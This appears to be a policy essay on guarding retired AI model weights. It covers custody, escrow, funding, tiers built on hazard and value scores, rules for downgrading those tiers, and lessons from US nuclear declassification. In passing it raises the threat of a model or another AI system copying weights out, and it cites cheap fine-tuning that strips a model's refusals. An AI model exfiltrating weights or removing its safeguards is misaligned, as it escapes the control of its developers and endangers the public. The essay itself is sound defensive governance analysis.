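Haggstrom objects mainly on security grounds. He imagines Anthropic discovering that a model it has already released is extremely good at designing biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because outsiders could steal them, or the model or another AI system could copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to keep the weights. A reader replied that the company could keep such a model offline for research and set a date for permanent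 deletion.

Anthropic's promise may already allow this. Its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, makes an exception for "extreme cases, such as if we were legally required to delete these weights". An extraordinarily dangerous model might count as an extreme case, although the company's only example is a legal requirement.

Offline storage would prevent most of the thefts Haggstrom fears, including those by other AI systems. Deletion gives better protection against insiders and future managers who might misuse the weights. But it can't be undone, so for most models it makes sense to store the weights offline first and decide later whether to delete them. For the kind of model Haggstrom describes, though, the possible harm from keeping the weights might outweigh anything researchers could learn from them.

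### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Anthropic preserved Claude Opus 3 and also kept it available after retiring it. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model in the company's chat service. Developers can apply for API access, and Anthropic intends to approve requests liberally.

In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and agreed to post the model's essays weekly for at least three months. Staff review the essays but don't edit them. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports criticism that gestures like this encourage vulnerable people to believe chatbots are conscious. It also reports that OpenAI shut down GPT-4o even though more than 20,000 people had signed petitions to keep it.

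Keeping a model in service requires keeping at least one copy of its weights online. The risk is probably small for Opus 3, which dates from March 2024, over a year before Anthropic first thought a model needed ASL-3 protection. Keeping Opus 4 in service would be riskier. Anthropic doesn't promise to keep other models in service, but it hopes to revive past models through its own service. To do so, it would have to put their weights back on connected servers and restore the safeguards against misuse.

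### Who pays to guard the archive?

As of mid-October 2026, Anthropic listed 19 retired models, 16 of them released before it introduced ASL-3. Only a small part of the archive therefore needs strong protection so far, but that part will grow as Anthropic retires newer models. Apart from Opus 3, the retired models bring in little or no revenue on Anthropic's own platforms.

Anthropic describes preservation as "a small and low-cost first step". That is plausible if "low-cost" refers to the price of storage and the company's existing security team can protect the archive. But Anthropic doesn't explain, in either the original promise or the update on Opus 3, how it will secure the stored weights or pay for decades of protection. The closest it comes is a general commitment in its safety policy to maintain ASL-3 protections.

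Under Claude's constitution, people who steal the model's weights have no legitimate authority over it, and Claude needn't support their efforts to oversee or correct it. This might make a stolen model less cooperative at first, but a thief could probably remove the behaviour through fine-tuning.

The likelihood of a theft from the archive is hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it apparently did not count leaks like those RAND cites. Thefts may go undiscovered or unreported, so the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

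### If the developer is sold or fails

A buyer that acquires a whole company normally gets its old model weights too. For example, SpaceX gained control of Grok 3 when it bought xAI in February 2026. The acquired company's legal duties continue after the purchase, but the new owner can usually rewrite its voluntary safety policies.

Bankruptcy creates a more direct conflict, because whoever manages the failed company has to raise money for its creditors. Retired weights could attract a rival who wants to study their design, or a buyer with worse motives. The US government can block some foreign purchases on security grounds, but this power wouldn't stop a careless American buyer.

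If nobody wants the weights, guarding them is only an expense, and American law generally lets a bankruptcy trustee abandon property that burdens the estate. But the US Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), a case about contaminated oil left at a failed waste-oil company's site. The Court held that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of state laws that reasonably protect public health or safety from identified hazards. Courts might extend this reasoning to dangerous weights, but only if some law already required the company to guard them.

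When a developer goes out of business, security staff leave, nobody pays the cloud bills, and liquidators may sell old servers without wiping the drives. Encryption would protect the weights on those drives, as long as the keys aren't sold with them.

thezvi pointed out that Anthropic's promise ended with the company, and suggested that it arrange for others to keep the weights until they were safe to release. In the constitution, Anthropic now says it will "try to find a way" to preserve them even if it ceases to exist. It doesn't name a custodian or set aside money for one.

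### Escrow

Under an escrow agreement, a neutral party holds something valuable and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. Software companies use escrow to reassure customers, who receive the source code if the supplier fails. An agreement for dangerous weights would instead need to keep them out of circulation if the developer fails.

There doesn't seem to be an established escrow scheme for retired weights, and the closest proposals address other problems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body holds the decryption key. Researchers could train and test the model, but nobody could use it outside authorised settings without the body's approval. Model locking is meant to control the release of new models, but the oversight body could also keep its key after a developer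 closed.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests keeping weights inside hardware that limits how people can use them, which could also help developers prove who has access, but calls this "not a complete solution on its own". A custodian would still need guards, money and clear rules about who may use or delete the weights.

Developers could set aside money for custody while a model still brings in revenue. Suppose guarding an archive separately would cost $500,000 a year and invested money earns 3% after inflation. Paying for this indefinitely would take a fund of about $16.7 million. If the weights needed guarding for only ten years, because an open-weight model would match them by then, about $4.3 million would be enough. Creditors might try to claim the money in a bankruptcy, so a legally separate trust would be safer than an account the developer owns.

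Sharing one custodian would cost each developer less, but thieves could then find several companies' models in one place. The custodian could therefore store the encrypted files while others, such as a regulator and a university, held enough of the key shares to prevent it from opening the files alone.

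## How should protection tiers treat a model that is worth little but still dangerous?

A company that considers only how much a theft would cost it will lower a model's security as the model's earnings fall. The simplest fix is to give each model one score for commercial value and another for misuse hazard, and set its protection tier by the higher score.

### The higher of two scores

The value score is the RAND security level that a company would choose if it counted only its own losses. The hazard score is the level that should keep the weights from people who could do serious harm with them. The model's protection tier is then

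tier = max(value score, hazard score).

In this invented example, one model may help novices make weapons and the other is harmless.

| Model | Value score | Hazard score | Higher of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, new | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Dangerous model, retired | SL1 | SL3 | SL3 | SL2 |
| Harmless model, new | SL3 | SL1 | SL3 | SL2 |
| Harmless model, retired | SL1 | SL1 | SL1 | SL1 |

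Averaging the scores would move the dangerous model from SL3 to SL2 on retirement, though a thief could do as much with it as before. Averaging would also underprotect the harmless model while it was still the company's main product. Taking the higher score avoids both mistakes. Protection can still fall as a model loses value, but not below the level its hazard requires.

Separate scores also show why a company keeps a model secret. If the hazard score is only SL1, the company can't cite public safety as its reason for refusing to share the weights with researchers.

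US agencies follow a similar rule when a document draws on several classified sources. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs most American classification, the document stays classified for the longest period that applies to any of its sources. By the same logic, a model fine-tuned or distilled from a dangerous one would start in the dangerous model's tier and leave it only after testing.

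Often nobody knows the hazard score yet. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (eCFR, 2018), a US federal regulation, requires people to protect material at the highest level it might need until a trained reviewer has examined it. Under the executive order, by contrast, if an official has examined something and still has significant doubt about the right level, the lower level applies. That makes sense for government documents, because secrecy keeps citizens from learning what their government does. It makes less sense for closed weights, which the public can't download at any security level. A company that is unsure about an old model can choose the higher tier with little downside for anyone else.

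### Published proposals

No published rule seems to set protection tiers for retired weights that are worth little but still dangerous. Most tier schemes for AI deal with who may use or download a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers open weights in tiers, based on demonstrated safety and the context of the risk rather than ideology or precedent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers of access to frontier AI, with limits on capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) is about classifying likely attackers before a developer publishes weights.

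*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes closest to proposing a hazard score. It says that publishing the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction is irresponsible, and calls for independent evaluation of any model suspected of having that capability. This standard applies regardless of the model's price or age.

A developer decides once whether to publish a model, but it may have to reconsider a stored model's tier whenever tests, open-weight models or defences improve. The higher-of-two rule and the comparison of downgrade rules below are therefore based on reasoning from related cases. No developer or regulator seems to have adopted them as a set.

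### Five rules for lowering the hazard score

The higher-of-two rule prevents a fall in value from weakening protection, but it doesn't cover when to lower the hazard score. A developer or regulator could use any of five rules for that.

| Rule: lower the score when... | Information it needs | Who could decide | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a set age | Release date | Nobody, since it takes effect on a date | Automatic declassification of ordinary US secrets |
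| An open-weight model matches it overall | Scores on a broad index | The developer or a regulator, from public figures | The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, which compared training compute |
| Open-weight models match it in each dangerous domain | The same hacking, biology and other tests for both | The developer, with outside evaluators | The EU Code's exemption, on its stricter reading |
| A fresh test finds it below the danger threshold | The weights, current tools and malicious fine-tuning | An outside reviewer, from tests the developer runs | OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before release |
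| Defences now stop what it can do | Data on software repairs, DNA screening, medical stocks and so on | A public body | None known |

A rule that lowers a model's protection tier at a fixed age is easy to apply, predictable, and hard for a company to manipulate. But it works only if every model becomes harmless at the same speed. A short period leaves dangerous models underprotected, while a long one makes staff spend years guarding models that anyone could replace with a free download. It is better to review a model when it reaches a set age than to downgrade it automatically.

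Overall parity is almost as easy to check, because organisations such as Epoch AI publish the scores. But it fails for models with uneven skills, such as one that is mediocre at most things and exceptional at biology.

Comparing models in each dangerous domain fixes that problem, but only for the domains someone has thought to list. The tests also have to be sensitive enough to distinguish the models. On one of the biology tests that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, the best open and closed models all scored within five points of the estimate for human experts, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Scores this close may mean that the models are equally useful to an attacker, or that the test misses whatever makes one of them more useful.

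A new hazard test is the most direct measure of what a thief could do with the weights today. Removing the model's refusals would cost the thief little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites Lermen and colleagues, who did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

Adding dangerous skills is the harder and more expensive part of the test, and the difficulty depends partly on how the developer trained the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a finding by O'Brien and colleagues that filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model over ten times as resistant to learning that material later as post-training safeguards did. A developer that filters its data could therefore have fewer old models to guard.

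The main weakness of a fresh hazard test is that testers can't tell whether a model lacks a dangerous capability or they failed to draw it out. A less skilled team would therefore clear more models, and a company that wanted to save money would have little reason to hire a better one. The result also goes out of date as techniques for drawing out capabilities improve.

Evidence that defences have adapted would justify moving a model to a lower protection tier, even if the model were as capable as ever. The test would be whether defenders had used Toner's adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads. A developer can't tell this from its own records, because it would need to know how many hospitals have updated their equipment and how many DNA suppliers screen their orders. A budget cut could also undo a defence after the developer had relaxed its security.

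### Three models under all five rules

Suppose a developer stores three models, each with a hazard score of SL3 or higher, and has an age rule that lowers a model's score three years after its release.

- The chat model is four years old. The developer gave it strong protection because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Open-weight models now beat it overall and in every dangerous domain, and a new test puts it below the danger threshold.
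- The biology model is also four years old and retired. Open-weight models beat it overall and at hacking, but none comes close in biology, and a new test puts it above the threshold.
- The cyber model had critical hacking ability when it came out, and its developer replaced it after six months. An open-weight model has just passed its overall score but is much worse at hacking.

The table also shows the cyber model two years after its replacement. By then, open-weight models match its hacking ability, and defenders have patched most well-maintained software but little old equipment.

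| Rule | Chat model | Biology model | Cyber model when replaced | Cyber model two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Lower | Lower | Keep | Keep |
| Overall parity | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Parity in each dangerous domain | Lower | Keep | Keep | Lower |
| Fresh hazard test | Lower | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Adapted defences | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Only the defence rule counts against downgrading the chat model, because nobody has shown that biological defences are much better than they were at its release. But the model gave attackers little help in the new test, so the defences have little to stop. Good defences can justify a downgrade, but a developer shouldn't have to wait for them if the model is harmless.

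The age and overall parity rules work worst for the biology model. Both would have weakened its protection even though a thief would get something that no free model provides. The overall parity rule fails in a similar way for the cyber model on the day it is replaced, when few of the flaws it can find have been fixed.

The hazard test and the domain comparison are hardest to reconcile for the cyber model two years later. The model is as dangerous as ever under the hazard test, or more so if tools have improved. According to the domain comparison, stealing it would give attackers nothing new, since they can download a model that hacks equally well. These results can both be true because the hazard test measures the danger of the model, while the comparison measures the danger added by its theft, which is all that security can prevent. If the comparison is sound, SL3 protections on this model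 would not make anyone safer and would do more good elsewhere.

The comparison with the open model is sound only if the evaluators give both models the same tools and malicious fine-tuning, and check that the attackers in question can run the open model privately. If they compared only published scores, the developer should follow the hazard test and keep the tier.

These cases suggest a combined rule. The developer lowers the hazard score if a fresh test puts the model below the danger threshold, or if open-weight models match it in every dangerous domain under equal elicitation. The model's age determines when it is next reviewed. A published overall score helps the developer decide whether to run a full comparison, since an open model that trails badly overall is less likely to match the old one in every domain. Once defences can be measured reliably, evidence about them could also lower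 the score for a particular kind of attack. Under this rule, the developer would downgrade the chat model now and the cyber model after two years, and would keep guarding the biology model.

Annual reviews might mean guarding a harmless model for up to 12 months too long, which costs little if the weights are offline. Downgrading a dangerous model a year too early is a much worse mistake, because it could let someone make a copy that nobody can recover. The combined rule therefore keeps a model in its current tier when a test is missing or inconclusive.

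### How US classification treats old secrets

The American classification system has faced a similar problem for decades. Most secrets matter less as they age, but a few stay dangerous long after the government has stopped using them. The system therefore sets a date for declassifying ordinary secrets but not nuclear ones.

The executive order defines its three levels by the damage that disclosure could do to national security. Top Secret means "exceptionally grave" damage, Secret means serious damage, and Confidential means lesser damage. The official who classifies something must set a date or event for its release. If the official can't name an earlier one, the default is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. Records of permanent historical value become public automatically at the end of their 25th year, even if nobody has reviewed them.

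An agency can exempt specific information from the 25-year rule on nine grounds. One, which Congressional Research Service (2025) still listed in December 2025, is that the information would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. The agency must normally notify an interagency panel at least a year ahead, explain why the information should stay secret longer, and propose a new date or event for its release, and the panel can refuse. Most exempt records become public after 50 years, but the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for 75, or longer if the panel approves.

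Agencies can write approved exemptions into the guides their staff use to classify documents, so they don't have to argue each case from the beginning. ISOO (2025), the office that oversees the system, issued new instructions on this in September 2025. A developer could similarly name in advance the capabilities that stop a model's protection from lapsing.

Restricted Data is a separate category for information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production and use of their special nuclear materials. According to eCFR, this information is "never automatically declassified". An authorised person has to decide to release it, even if the document also contains ordinary secrets with an expiry date. Under eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed to be Restricted Data "whether in the active stockpile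 or retired". A retired bomb has no military use to its owner, but its design could still help someone else build one.

### When an age rule released nuclear secrets

In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify historically valuable records that were at least 25 years old. Saldarini (2000), in *Nuclear secrets mistakenly declassified*, reports that agencies following the order accidentally released nuclear weapon design information. Congress then required page-by-page reviews of the more sensitive records and told the Energy Secretary to report every known mistake. This led to the Department of Energy's *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999).

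In one such report, the Department of Energy describes 288 documents that officials had to withdraw from public access. They contained design information about the first generations of nuclear weapons, but a beginner might find an early, simple design more useful than a modern one. The same could be true of an old AI model that is small enough to run on cheap equipment.

The 25-year rule was not meant to cover nuclear secrets. Many of the 288 documents had the wrong markings, some since they were written, so reviewers had no warning of what they contained. An exemption for dangerous models could fail in the same way if staff copied the weights to a drive labelled only with an internal project name. Every copy, including compressed and fine-tuned versions, would need a label with its hazard score.

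Checking for such mistakes took a lot of work. The Department of Energy later examined about 1.28 million more pages that were already public and found another 489 documents with nuclear secrets, or about one for every 2,600 pages. It also increased its staff auditing other agencies' reviews from 15 to 44. According to a letter from the department, these staff stopped the release of about 2,250 documents that other agencies had wrongly declassified. A developer has an easier task because it holds dozens of models rather than millions of pages, but it still has to find all the copies.

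The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) still forbids the Energy Secretary to apply automatic declassification if doing so could release Restricted Data. Another section requires agencies to plan to review records page by page unless the records are highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets. This sensibly limits the burden of an exemption because reviewers can skip records that are almost certainly safe, but someone first has to set criteria for identifying them.

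### What carries over to model weights

The classification rules support scoring value and hazard separately. They forbid officials from keeping information secret to restrain competition, prevent embarrassment or hide mistakes. A developer may keep weights secret for competitive reasons, since the weights are its property, but those reasons should count toward the value score and not the hazard score. Otherwise the company could present ordinary business secrecy as public safety.

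The release of an open-weight model that matches an old model could prompt a decision about whether to keep protecting the old one, without settling the outcome. Government secrecy rules treat public knowledge in a similar way. Under the executive order, a leak of identical or similar information doesn't automatically end a secret's protection. Under the nuclear rules, public knowledge is one consideration among several. Officials ask whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to experts, that keeping it secret would make the whole system less credible. They also ask whether publication would help terrorists or hostile states, and whether it would benefit public debate or economic growth.

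The order restricts when an agency can make released information secret again. Among other conditions, the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. The ability to recover copies also limits whether a developer can reverse a downgrade in practice, so the developer should keep its register of copies after downgrading a model, even if it relaxes everything else.

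If an agency closes without a successor, another provision makes whoever holds its secret records responsible for them. The holder can declassify the records after consulting other agencies with an interest in them. A similar rule could cover a failed developer's weights.

### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear secrecy works on a timescale of decades partly because building a bomb takes materials that governments control, as well as a design. Open-weight models have recently matched leading closed models within months, and anyone with suitable computers can use them. If weights could leave a protected tier only through a formal decision by a busy agency, many would stay there long after it stopped mattering whether they were protected. Reviews should happen about once a year, rather than every 25 years.

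It is also more feasible to guard a particular set of weights than the methods behind it, because people can memorise ideas but not terabytes of weights. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars disagree about the value of secrecy. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where the United States developed the atomic bomb, so rivals would stay close behind. His argument is a good reason to doubt that guarding weights can keep a capability rare for long, but doing so can still delay attackers until someone else trains an equivalent model.

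Weights moved to a lower tier also stay private unless somebody steals or publishes them, unlike a declassified document, which can go to anyone. A developer can therefore lower protection one level at a time, for instance from SL4 to SL3, and look for signs of trouble before going further. Publishing the weights should require a separate decision with a stricter test.

The legal basis also differs. The executive order covers information the government owns, produces or controls. Restricted Data can reach further, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that new private research on atomic weapons would be "born secret", or secret from the moment someone produces it. But only the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing and with a public notice. These rules cover nuclear matters and don't mention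 AI models, so a government that wanted similar power over weights would probably need a new law.

### Cost

Critics could object that strong security for worthless assets is a waste of money. Whether it is depends on how much harm a theft would add. Keeping the higher tier for another year is worthwhile if

Δp × M > K,

where Δp is how much the extra protection lowers the chance of theft that year, M is the expected harm a theft would add, and K is the extra cost.

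Suppose an offline archive costs an extra $200,000 a year and lowers the chance of theft by half a percentage point. It pays for itself if M is over $40 million. A 1% chance that a theft leads to a $10 billion disaster alone adds $100 million to M. But if open-weight models cut M to $5 million, the critics would be right that the same spending is a waste.

These figures are invented, and a real Δp is very hard to estimate. The inequality also includes harm to everyone. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little, as in the Gordon–Loeb example, so it would take some outside obligation to keep the model in the higher tier.

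### Over-classification

A more serious worry is that nothing would leave the protected tier. A manager who approves a downgrade may be blamed if the model is then stolen, while nobody is blamed for keeping a harmless model locked up. American government secrecy has moved in that direction. David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?* describes how later orders postponed the deadlines of the 1995 declassification programme and added grounds for exemption, so that few high-level records reached the public.

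The executive order contains several remedies. People with authorised access may challenge a classification without facing retribution, and can appeal to the interagency panel. Agencies must periodically review their guidance against an up-to-date estimate of the damage from disclosure. Anyone can request a review of a particular secret, but an agency can refuse if it has reviewed that secret within the past two years. If an agency takes too long to decide on records that another office has referred to it, it loses the right to decide and its information in those records becomes public.

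Most of these would suit an archive of weights. Staff could challenge a hazard score in either direction, and researchers could ask for a review of a model they wanted to study. The penalty for delay is harder to copy, because a missed deadline shouldn't leave a model unprotected if it might help someone build a weapon. The penalty could apply only to models that have never come near a danger threshold. If a review of any other model were late, outside testers would evaluate it at the company's expense.

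### Research access

Strict storage would keep out scientists as well as thieves, but research could still continue. A developer could run the model on an isolated machine, let visiting scientists examine its inner workings, and check what they take away. That would be slower than downloading the weights. The developer could also turn away critics, but an independent panel could handle applications to make this less likely.

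The executive order allows officials, in exceptional cases, to release information that still qualifies as secret if the public interest outweighs the expected damage. A similar exception for weights should be narrower. Releasing a document can expose wrongdoing that citizens need to know about, whereas researchers can answer most questions about an old model by studying it in a secure room. They would have a stronger case for release if a company refused them that access.

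### The burden on small developers

Hazard tiers could burden small companies. If a company hired an SL3 security team only to guard old weights, at the $7.2 million a year assumed for the archive, and this lowered the chance of theft by the same half a percentage point, M would have to exceed $1.44 billion to justify the expense. A small developer would do better to use a shared custodian or delete a dangerous model it no longer needs.

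Exempting small companies would be risky, because a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of its owner. One alternative is to exempt models that involve little new training. The AI Diffusion Rule did something similar for models derived from open-weight ones. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it controlled them only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. A threshold like that would spare almost every small company. But fine-tuning on good specialist data can add dangerous skill with far less computing, so the exemption shouldn't cover companies that deliberately train models in biology or hacking. Everyone else could run a short screening test and pay for full hazard tests only if the result was worrying.

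### Companies grading their own models

The company that saves money from a downgrade would also hold most of the evidence for it. It could choose a weak testing team, compare its model with a carefully tuned open one, or define the dangerous domains so that they exclude its model's best skill. Publishing a summary of the tests would help, but outsiders can't repeat the tests without the weights.

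The executive order is only a partial guide, because its outside checks mostly guard against too much secrecy, while a developer with old weights is tempted to protect them too little. The nuclear rules fit better, since an agency that holds a document with Restricted Data can't declassify it on its own authority. Only an authorised person at the Department of Energy, or someone to whom the department has delegated the power, can do that.

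A comparable rule for weights would let a company raise a hazard score whenever it liked but require an independent evaluator's approval to lower one. The evaluator would need access to the model and enough skill to attack it properly. People with that skill are scarce, and an evaluator that depends on developers for its income might be reluctant to refuse them a lower score. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators and charging developers a common fee. Until such a system exists, a company could commit to leaving the score unchanged whenever it can't find a willing and qualified evaluator.
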